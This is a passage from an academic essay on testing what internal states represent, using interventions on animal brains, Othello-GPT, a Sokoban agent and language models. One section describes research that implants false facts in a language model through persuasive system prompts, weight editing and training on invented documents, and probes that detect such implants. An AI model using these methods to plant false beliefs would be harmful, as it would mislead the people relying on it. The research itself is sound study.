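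"Direction of motion" may also be too simple a description of what the stimulated neurons signal. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in a related visual area whose neurons preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating it biased a monkey towards "clockwise" when the pattern was rotating and towards "rightward" when it was moving sideways. In MT itself, *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used an image of a rotating cylinder, made of two transparent sheets of dots moving in opposite directions. The cylinder's apparent direction of rotation depends on which sheet is in front. A signal for rightward motion at every depth would favour neither rotation, but stimulation could bias which rotation the monkeys reported. Some MT neurons therefore seem to contribute a signal for motion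 at a particular depth.

The mice might have licked early because the stimulated cells represent the reward zone, because they signal that a reward is due, or because they simply drive licking. Stimulating the start-zone cells helps to separate these explanations, because neither licking nor reward normally accompanies their activity. These cells are normally active while the mouse is running fast, so they could encode a command to run. But stimulating them did not significantly change running speed at the time, and the mice overran the reward zone only after the stimulation had ended. This suggests that the start-zone cells, at least, represent place.

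The freezing in box A supports the view that the labelled cells represent something less specific than a location. Robinson and colleagues cite evidence that the cells labelled in such experiments respond mostly to the setting as a whole, so they may represent box A but no particular location in it.

In the fly, the heading is easier to separate from the action. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that compares the fly's heading with its goal, both relative to the outside world, and produces a signal for steering the body. The same bump position can therefore lead to a left turn with one goal and a right turn with another, which would not happen if the bump were a command to turn.

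*Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports that the offset between the bar's angle and the bump's position differs between flies and can change, so a given bump position does not correspond to the same heading in every fly. To give a fly the state for a particular heading, an experimenter must first record where that fly's bump is when it actually faces that way.

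## Trained networks: board games, puzzles and language

As with the fly's compass, researchers must find out which of a trained network's many internal values correspond to which object before they can set those values to the wrong one. But they can read and change any of the values exactly, as in a simulated agent.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

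Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "D3, E3". They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on far fewer championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games can't explain this accuracy, because when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on games the network had never seen was still only 0.02%.

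The network might keep track of the board, or it might rely on many rules about which moves tend to follow which. The wrong-object test can help decide between these two explanations. The present object is the board the moves have produced, and the represented object is a board that differs from it in one square.

The rules determine exactly how changing one disc affects the legal moves on other squares. Suppose five squares in a row are empty, white, black, black and empty, it is black's turn, and no other lines matter. Black can play on the first square, which traps the white disc, but not on the fifth. Neither move would be legal if the second square held a black disc instead, and both would be legal if the fourth held a white one. If a network works out legal moves from the board, then changing its internal state for one square should therefore change its predictions for particular other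 squares.

### Reading the board and changing one square

Othello-GPT represents the game so far as 512 numbers at each of its eight layers. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Nonlinear probes trained on an untrained Othello-GPT got about 26% wrong.

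To change a square, they used the nonlinear probe in reverse. Training a probe means adjusting the probe until its reading fits the board. Here they held the probe fixed and adjusted the network's state until the reading fitted the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the state, p(x) is the probe's reading of it, B′ is the altered board, and L measures how far the reading is from B′. The derivative gives the direction in which L grows fastest, so a small step of size α in the opposite direction brings the reading closer to B′.

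Editing a single layer had some effect, but Li and colleagues got the best results by editing the state at the fourth layer and every layer after it. Later layers can undo a single edit because they also draw on the states for earlier moves, which still fit the real board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, but the network stopped restoring it after further edits at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network gradually writes the board while already using it. An experimenter may therefore have to edit several layers to control the network's representation of the board, though one layer may be enough to read it.

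To score the result, Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves. Each illegal move in the network's list counts as one error, as does each legal move missing from it. Because the two lists have the same length, every illegal move there produces two errors.

| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
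|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Without the edit, the network's list has an average of 1.34 moves that don't fit the altered board. The number is small because changing one disc leaves most legal moves unchanged. With the edit, the network lists about one wrong move per 17 boards, or one per 33 for boards that no legal game can reach.

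If the undisturbed network makes almost no errors on boards of the first kind, the transfer score is about (2.68 − 0.12)/2.68, or 0.96. Boards of the second kind have no proper transfer score, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them and the network's normal behaviour there can't be measured. The network also has no normal state for such a board, so the experimenter has to assemble one, and it is unclear whether the network could ever have been in that state. These boards do provide evidence that the network combines its states for individual squares, because a network that had learned a separate response to each familiar position would have had no response ready for an impossible one.

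The network could have failed this test in many ways. A badly disturbed network would be unlikely to list nearly all the right moves for a board it had not been given, so the result is much more specific than an agent's choice between catching and avoiding. It also weakens an objection to nonlinear probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may itself compute the board from whatever record of the moves the network contains. If only the probe computed the board, there would be little reason to expect the network's predictions to change along with the probe's reading.

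Li and colleagues also used the edits to explain individual predictions. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

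### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network studied by Li and colleagues records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so its code for a black disc changes with every turn. A linear probe could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly for 99.6% of squares, while a linear probe for black, white and empty never did better than about 75%. Li and colleagues had probed for black, white and empty, and concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network's code for the board was nonlinear.

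A little algebra shows why the second probe does badly. For an occupied square, let r be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let p be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then the colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = r × p

If r and p are independent and each is 1 half the time, a disc that is "mine" is black half the time and white the other half, so r alone carries no information about colour, and neither does p. A nonlinear probe can multiply r and p, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of r and p equals their product. The linear probe still gets many squares right, partly because whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

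The new code made the edits much simpler. To turn "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the state at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 that the older method reached in their comparison. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

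Vector addition also gives better evidence about what the edited state does. The older method computes a new change for every position, and that change might alter the predicted moves in a way that has little to do with the board. Vector addition uses the same direction for "D4 is mine" on every board, though the consequences differ. On one board, adding it should make a move on C4 illegal, because D4 no longer holds an opponent's disc to trap. On another, it should make a move on F4 legal, because that move now traps an opponent's disc on E4. A direction that simply promoted or suppressed certain moves would not produce the right moves for both altered boards.

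Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. When they subtracted this direction for one such disc, the network tended to predict moves as if the disc had not changed colour. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this edit was less complete than changing the square directly.

If the network always worked out legal moves from the board, the correct board should become readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But they found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the moves sometimes became readable first, and this happened more often towards the end. The network may have a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet the edits still worked when tested on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. This shows that the board state can control the moves late in the game, but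 editing all eight layers may override another method that the network uses when it is not edited.

### Later work on the Othello board

More recent studies confirm the central findings. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the original network again on 1,000 new random games. The network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions, and the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was about 99% accurate. A player who has no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't record passes. Even just after a pass, the network predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time, so it can usually infer that the same player moves again. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for more structure in the network's internal representation. It points out that separate probes for each square don't account for squares and colours being distinct concepts,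 which the network might represent in a shared way.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the edits on networks that had learned two versions of the game at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. The researchers trained one set of probes on ordinary Othello and another on the variant, then used each set to edit the network's representation of the board during both games. Probes trained on the other game worked nearly as well as probes trained on the game being played.

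This suggests that the network uses one code for the board in both games. It also shows that a successful edit doesn't identify the exact direction the network uses. In the variant with disappearing discs, the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. A push along one direction therefore moves the network's state about 0.67 times as far along the other, so an edit along a roughly correct direction can succeed if the push is large enough. Chawla and colleagues pushed at all eight layers, with a strength they say they had not fully optimised.

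Chawla and colleagues also changed the network's internal state for which game was being played. Many lists of moves are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards and so to different legal moves. On such lists, of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Pushing a small group of components towards "ordinary Othello" raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards the variant lowered it to 1%. Pushing a control component in the same part of the network made no difference. The moves so far fit both games, so neither is really the wrong one, but the test shows which internal state decides between them.

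Ablating the same components lowered the probability that the network gave to valid moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%, so a researcher who measured only overall performance would have thought them unimportant. But the probability of moves valid only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The components matter mostly in the few cases where a move is valid in one game but not the other.

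Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared their internal states. After a linear transformation, the states of one model closely matched those of another. In some cases the matching was up to 99% accurate even when the researchers didn't specify which states should correspond. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier studies provided. It is good evidence that different models organise the game in a similar way, but it doesn't show that any of them uses this organisation to choose moves, for which the edits are stronger evidence.

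Other researchers doubt that "world model" is the right description. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. They invent tasks in which every board has a label, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and they retrain the network on a small sample. They repeat this many times with different labels and measure two things:

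- **Respecting the board:** how often two lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing boards:** how often two lists that lead to different boards get different predictions.

Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello models generalised according to the set of legal next moves rather than the board. Such a model tends to give two different boards the same label if they allow the same moves. A network that had organised its knowledge around the board should do well on both measures.

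Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the edits, which concern the task the network originally learned. For that task, the board matters only for determining which moves are legal. The network could use the board in its middle layers to find those moves, and keep little else in its last layers that a new task could use. The result does suggest that the board is less available for other purposes than the term "world model" implies, since someone who can picture the board could also count the discs or judge who is winning.

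The training games also matter. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier work on a version of the network trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one list of moves and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when a few of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, probably because random play reaches each kind of position in many more ways. Cao and colleagues themselves found that the random-game version gives little probability to illegal moves, though the figure rises to 7.1% near the end of the game.

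The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work to show that language models build world models, and he connected this with understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) draws the narrower conclusion that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, as the edits show. Calling this a world model, on the paper's account, doesn't add evidence for any wider ability. That seems right, and the narrower claim is the one the wrong-object test supports.

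### A puzzle-solving agent with the wrong plan

Othello-GPT predicts moves but doesn't pursue a goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves Sokoban puzzles. In each puzzle, the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the puzzle works.

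The agent's network has three layers, and each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts that would be useful for planning:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never".

Both concepts concern the future, so Bush and colleagues could label a square only after watching the agent finish the level. Linear probes given just the 32 numbers for a square predicted both concepts far better than probes given the puzzle itself. When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also improved when they made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if it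 was using the time to plan.

To test whether these states guide the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent can walk to the boxes by either route in "Agent-Shortcut" levels, and can push one of the boxes to its target by either route in "Box-Shortcut" levels. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector at squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

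As a control, they did the same with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The figures are averages over five trained and five untrained probes.

| Levels | Layer changed | Success with trained probes | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent-Shortcut | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
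| Box-Shortcut | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box-Shortcut | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better in every case, but the random ones did surprisingly well in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The random vectors' success rates also varied widely, with an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points at the third layer. Since there were only five values and none was below zero, at least one random vector must have succeeded in about 69% of the levels or more. Random vectors probably did well in these levels because almost any strong disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it, leaving only the long route. The third-layer result for Box-Shortcut levels is therefore the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

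The evidence is also a little less precise than it looks, because the 200 levels of each type came from 25 designs, each used in eight rotations and reflections. If a design happens to make the long route attractive, all eight versions of it may be successes.

Other details support the view that the imposed state acts as part of a plan. The researchers imposed a direction at only one square of the long route. In the examples they show, the agent's own states for the rest of the board then changed to form a route that continued from there. A vector that only triggered the next step would not explain this. They also report interventions with the opposite aim, which steered the agent towards good solutions in levels it could not normally solve.

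The intervention here imposes a plan rather than an object. It doesn't add a wall across the short route to the agent's representation of the level, which may still be entirely accurate. If the agent then takes the long route, even its representation of where it will step next turns out to be accurate. The mismatch is that the agent has a bad plan for the puzzle, whereas Othello-GPT has a false representation of the board.

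### Three ways to make a language model wrong

People may say a language model has been given a "false belief" after a researcher sets an activation, gives the model false input or trains it on false documents. These methods can produce the same wrong answer, but they provide different evidence about internal states.

A researcher could use two stories to test whether a certain internal state of a language model represents what a character believes. In the first, Anna watches Ben move her keys from a drawer to a shelf, so the model should answer "on the shelf" when asked where she will look for them. The second is the same except that Anna is out of the room when Ben moves the keys. The researcher records the state while the model reads the second story and copies it into the model while it reads the first. If the state represents Anna's belief, the model should now answer that she will look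 in the drawer.

The researcher should also ask where the keys really are. The answer should still be "on the shelf", because the keys end up there in both stories. If it changes to "in the drawer", the copied state probably carried information about the keys themselves, and the first answer is not good evidence of a separate representation of Anna's belief.

Giving the model the second story from the start would not show which internal state causes the new answer, although it would be easier. Replacing a large falling block with a small one has the same limitation.

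Training changes the model more permanently. Suppose a researcher trains a model on thousands of documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Training adjusts the connections between the model's units, so it may change the model's internal states for many inputs, including some unrelated to cakes. If the model later recommends 450°F, the researcher knows that training had an effect, but not which internal state is responsible. To isolate an internal state, the researcher must copy or set an activation while leaving the text and the connections unchanged.

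False input and false training can still help answer a different question, which is how widely a belief affects a model's outputs. Editing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal state changed the predicted moves for other squares, not just the probe's reading of the edited square. A belief about cakes should likewise affect more than the answer to a direct question about baking temperatures.

### Implanted facts and their consequences

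Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared several ways of implanting 24 false facts in a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned recent events the model could not have known about, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted something in its training, and the most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, conflicted with basic knowledge.

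They used three methods:

- **False prompts:** They put a persuasive description of the false fact in the system prompt, the text of instructions that comes before a conversation. For each fact, another model wrote 20 such prompts, and they kept the most effective.
- **Model editing:** They used a technique called AlphaEdit to change selected connections in the model, one short claim at a time.
- **False documents:** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

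None of these methods sets an activation. Model editing is the most similar because it targets a particular place in the network, but it changes how the model responds to later inputs rather than its state at one moment.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far the false facts spread by setting tasks that depended on them only indirectly. A model given the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write the program for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The last task requires several steps of reasoning, since a higher temperature could wear out ovens sooner. Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

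The false prompts and the false documents both did well on these tasks, except with the most extreme facts. Model editing did badly, often changing the answer to one question about a fact but not the answers to related ones. A similar failure in Othello-GPT would be an edit that changed the probe's reading of a disc but not the legal moves around it.

These tests are harder to pass than direct questions, but they don't always show that a model worked out the consequences for itself. The descriptions behind the prompts and documents were several paragraphs long and included supporting arguments and possible implications of the false fact, so a model could sometimes repeat an implication it had read. For the most recent events, even the original model gave many answers that fitted the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the claim that they had not happened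 seemed plausible.

A more basic objection is that a model given a false system prompt can score well on tests of indirect consequences even if it is only going along with the prompt. An actor playing a baker from a world with hotter ovens could also write the oven program and estimate the maintenance budget. Doing this well requires the actor to draw the right conclusions from the false fact, but not to believe it.

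Slocum and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models would keep a false claim when challenged. They told a model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns of conversation. Models given the false claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on false documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. Encouraging another trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text), also made little difference to its false beliefs.

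They conclude that the prompted models had not really believed the false facts. This may be right, but a model can believe something and still give it up when challenged. Someone who believes a false report may drop it as soon as a friend explains what is wrong with it, and this is usually reasonable. One of the tests also tells the model to ignore what it has learned. This conflicts with the prompted model's earlier instruction, so following it shows little about what the model believed before. The arguments in the four-turn debate are a fairer test, but a model still scores higher there if it sticks to the false fact than if a good argument persuades it.

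The trained models were not always consistent either. The model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Describing this model simply as believing or disbelieving the law would be misleading, because whatever state the training produced guides only some of its answers.

### Reading implanted beliefs from the inside

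Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, using general knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts, and then applied the probes to the false facts. After both false prompts and training on false documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original true claim as false. The most extreme facts were again the exception.

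The prompted models passed this test too. Either the probe doesn't measure belief, or the prompted models believed the false facts until someone challenged them. The probe can't show which is true because it only reads a state.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for the others. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible of those implanted with false documents, including all of the recent events and three of the five false claims about earlier events.

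A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied partly on traces of this wording. The true implanted facts were meant to control for such side effects of training, but they may not have controlled for all of them.

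An intervention could test whether the model uses the difference between an implanted falsehood and genuine knowledge. A researcher could push the model's state along the direction that separates the two while the model estimates the bakery's maintenance costs. If the direction marks disbelief and the model uses it, pushing towards "false" should bring the estimate back to one that fits ovens at 350°F, and pushing towards "true" should make the model defend 450°F more firmly when challenged. If the direction only reflects the documents' style, neither push should have these effects.

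## Content: the object, a correlated feature or an action

When the agent with fifty units moves under large blocks because its candidate units have their "small" values, those units evidently guide its movement, but what they stand for is less clear. Every small block the agent has met was also narrow, and the correct action was always to catch it. So the units could stand for the small block, one of its features, such as its width, or the action of catching.

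### Size or a command to catch

More trials with the same rule can't distinguish a stored size from a stored command to catch. A belief about an object, unlike a command, can lead to different actions. Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin point out in *Evolving artificial minds and brains* that someone who believes there is beer ahead will move towards it if she wants beer and away from it if she is afraid of it. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two by changing what the agent should do about a small block.

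Suppose the agent learns two rules. Under the ordinary rule, it must catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and under the reverse rule, it must do the opposite. A light shows which rule applies, but it comes on only after the sensors can no longer distinguish the two sizes. The experimenter drops a large block, sets the agent's internal state to "small", and then turns on the light.

| What guides the movement | Ordinary rule: catch small, avoid large | Reverse rule: catch large, avoid small |
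|---|---|---|
| The imposed state, as a stand-in for a small block | Catches | Avoids |
| The imposed state, as a command to catch | Catches | Catches |
| The large block that is present | Avoids | Catches |

The experimenter needs to test both rules, because only the size account predicts a high transfer score under both. Under the ordinary rule, the size account and the command account predict the same movement. Under the reverse rule, an agent that obeys a command to catch behaves the same as one that ignores the imposed state. Suppose that under the reverse rule the undisturbed agent catches 97 of 100 large blocks and 3 of 100 small ones, and that with the "small" state imposed it catches only 15 of 100 large ones. The transfer score is then (15 − 97)/(3 − 97), or 0.87. If the state were a command to catch, the score would be near 0.

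The light that tells the agent the rule has to come on after the experimenter changes the agent's state. Otherwise, the agent could use the size and the rule to make a decision before the change. A donor state recorded after the light might also contain a decision, so donor states should be recorded before it.

The state might instead be a provisional plan to catch the block, which the light for the reverse rule turns into a plan to avoid it. This account makes the same predictions as the size account, so separating the two would take a third rule, such as one that sends the agent to the left wall for a small block and to the right wall for a large one. A plan to catch or avoid the block doesn't specify a wall. A sceptic could then propose that the state holds a list of commands, one for each rule. But that list would specify what to do about a small block under every rule the agent knows,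 so it would differ very little from a stored size.

The result applies only to an agent that has learned both rules, and learning the second may have created a need to store size. In the original two-unit agent, M feeds straight into the motors, and "small block" and "move towards" describe it about equally well. "Small block" becomes the better description if the agent also compares M with the size it feels when the block lands, because a command to move can't be right or wrong about size.

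Some agents combine their states flexibly without being taught several rules. In flies, the same compass reading leads to opposite turns under different goals. Mandik and colleagues evolved simulated worms, modelled on the nematode *C. elegans*, that find food by following a chemical to its highest concentration. A single sensor registers the concentration where the worm is but not the direction in which it increases, so the worm has to compare current and earlier readings. Worms whose networks let signals circulate, which preserved a trace of earlier readings, used their sensor to find food. When signals could only pass forward, worms with a sensor did no better than worms without one.

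Mandik and colleagues treat the circulating signal as a memory of past concentration and distinguish it from the commands that contract the worm's muscles. If the worm remembers a concentration of 5, it should keep going when the present reading is 6 and turn when it is 4, so the memory doesn't dictate an action by itself. Comparing whole networks shows that the worms need a memory, but is weaker evidence about what a particular signal stands for. An experimenter could get better evidence from a wrong-object test, by imposing the memory of a low concentration on a worm that is swimming away from its food and seeing whether it carries on.

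A state that turns out to be a command to catch does not stand in for a block, but it may still be a representation. Mandik and colleagues count commands as representations of muscle contractions, and the Sokoban agent's plans were about its own future moves.

### Features that usually go together

Even if the state is not a command to act, the experimenter still has to find out which property of the object it is about. Suppose an agent has learned to catch narrow circles and avoid wide diamonds. Its state for the circles might be about their shape or their width. To find out which, the experimenter can make wide circles and narrow diamonds, record the agent's state for each, and impose these states on the agent while a wide diamond is falling.

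| Object from which the donor state comes | Prediction if the state is about shape | Prediction if the state is about width |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow circle | Catches | Catches |
| Narrow diamond | Avoids | Catches |
| Wide circle | Catches | Avoids |

Beer's and Fitzpatrick's agents relied mainly on width, so an experimenter might expect them to give the results in the right-hand column. But "width" could mean an object's physical width or the angle it takes up in the agent's view. At a fixed distance the two increase together, so separating them requires wide objects far away and narrow ones close up. Each new pair of objects can rule out a candidate for what the state represents, but other candidates will always remain.

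Suppose that the agent could meet 20 kinds of object and the experimenter has tested 12 of them. Each of the other 8 kinds might or might not belong to the category that the state stands for, so 2⁸ = 256 categories fit the results. Most of them are bizarre, such as "narrow things and wide purple stars", and a sensible researcher will ignore them because they seem unnatural, although the data do not rule them out. Even testing all 20 kinds would not separate features that always occur together, such as being at most 33 units wide and being able to drop through a gap of that width.

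Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms. If frogs process the cutouts and worms by the same internal mechanism, they must detect prey by features the two share. Scientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and controls the strike, but they still disagree about whether its activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". The cutouts show which features trigger the state but don't settle this disagreement, because a frog that strikes at cardboard could be mistaking it for food or correctly detecting a small moving object.

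An experimenter can also take away the usual feature and keep what it normally indicates. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) describes a two-decade dispute over whether chimpanzees represent what a rival sees or only its line of gaze, the straight line from its eyes to the nearest solid object. Low-ranking chimpanzees tend to take food that a dominant rival can't see. Both accounts fit the results as long as the rival's gaze is visible.

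Ravens allow a better test because they hide food and guard it when other ravens are watching. Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber trained ravens to use a peephole to find out where a person was hiding food, which the ravens then stole. Later, each raven hid food next to a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven on the other side. The ravens behaved as they did when a visible rival was watching through the open window, and differently from when they could hear a rival that couldn't see them. They had no gaze to follow, so Buckner concludes that ravens represent seeing. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, and one could still say that the ravens represent "a line of gaze or an open peephole", but nobody would have predicted the result from that description.

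### Horses and cows at night

The sceptic's "or" raises the disjunction problem again, as did the brain region that responds to both faces and electrical outlets. Suppose a person has an internal state whenever she sees a horse, and sometimes when she sees a cow at night. The state may mean "horse" and be wrong about the cows, or it may mean "horse or cow at night" and always be right. A researcher who knows only when the state occurs has no reason to prefer the first reading, and the second fits those occurrences better. Adding another "or" to the state's meaning can explain away any other mistake in the same way.

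The problem affects the wrong-object test too. Someone could claim that the "small" state means "small block, or large block during an experiment". The agent that moves under a large block would then be right about the block. Dropping more blocks can't refute this, because the description is true whenever the state occurs. The finding that the state makes the agent treat a large block as it normally treats a small one holds on either reading, but whether the agent is mistaken depends on what gives the state its content.

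### What learning rewarded

One answer is that an internal state's history determines its content. Buckner discusses Fred Dretske's version of this view. As an animal learns, an internal state may gain control of a movement because it correlates with some condition in the world, and so acquire the function of indicating that condition. In the invented agent, the "small" state gained control of catching because it correlated with small blocks. The agent was never rewarded for catching large blocks during experiments, so the imposed state is an error.

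Buckner argues that Dretske's view struggles to give states a definite content while also allowing for mistakes. Suppose that during learning the person's state occurred 100 times, for 90 horses and 10 cows at night. If a state can mean only what was present every time, this one can mean "horse or cow at night" but not "horse". It could then be wrong only later, if she moved somewhere with different animals. If being present 90% of the time is enough, "horse" qualifies, but so do "large animal" and many other descriptions. In Buckner's own example, a state that makes a bird snap at its food correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. All of these also correlate with being fed, so the reward doesn't single one out.

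Researchers often have a record of what a trained network learned from, which may make this approach easier to apply. But training scores the network's outputs, so the record doesn't directly show what any one internal state is for. In Othello-GPT, training favored the state for a disc because it improved the predicted moves, and it would have improved them whether it was about the disc or about the disc's effect on legal moves.

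A historical view also has the odd consequence that if an exact copy of the trained agent came together by accident, its states could not be errors, because they would have no history. The copy would still behave just like the original in every wrong-object test.

### What the agent would correct

Buckner instead defines a state's content by future learning, as the property the state would track better if the agent revised it by learning from its own errors. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities do not show that she meant only cats. But children reliably learn to exclude tigers, so on this theory her representation already meant "cat", and she was wrong about the tiger.

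This can sound as if future events determine what a state means now. Buckner replies that the agent detects each mistake when it happens, by comparing what it expects with what it senses. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, she may give more weight to quacking in future and less to floating on water. She doesn't need to know where this learning will end. A change can also be for the worse, but it will then lead to more failed expectations and further changes. The state's content is the property this process is likely to settle on.

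The theory clearly implies that the person's state when she sees a cow at night means "horse" if a closer look would teach her to stop having that state for such cows. People can recover from their mistakes in this way, but frogs, as Jerry Fodor observed, will apparently go on striking at small pellets forever. Buckner concludes that frogs lack this kind of content, though their states may have a simpler kind. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski require only that an agent can detect its errors, while Buckner also requires that it tend to change in ways that make those errors less frequent.

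By this standard, whether an imposed state is an error depends on the agent's capacity to learn. If the agent feels a large block land and would normally adjust its "small" state after such a surprise, the state misrepresents the block. An agent with fixed connections never corrects anything, so its states do not have this kind of content, however well it does in the wrong-object test. The same is true of a network such as Othello-GPT if it gets no further training.

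If the test is repeated often enough on an agent that learns, the agent may learn to distrust its "small" state or connect it to a different movement, even though its sensors and early processing were working properly and the experimenter caused the error. Buckner defines content relative to an environment, and an experimenter who keeps intervening changes that environment. It would be better to switch learning off during the test, where possible, and to ask what the agent would have corrected in its usual surroundings.

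### The state's place in a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a third source of content, the role that a state plays in a computation. In one of their examples, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple model of how she does this has two intermediate variables, one for whether the shapes match and one for whether the faces match, and outputs "yes" when the variables agree. Given that the inputs stand for the shapes and faces, the second variable represents whether the faces have the same expression, because of what sets it and how it affects the output.

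Suppose both faces are smiling, and an experimenter sets the second variable to "different". Geiger and colleagues say that this variable now has an incorrect value, and the answer will be wrong as long as the variable for the shapes is right. This is a wrong-object test on an abstract model. The value is incorrect because the model specifies what value the variable should have for two smiling faces.

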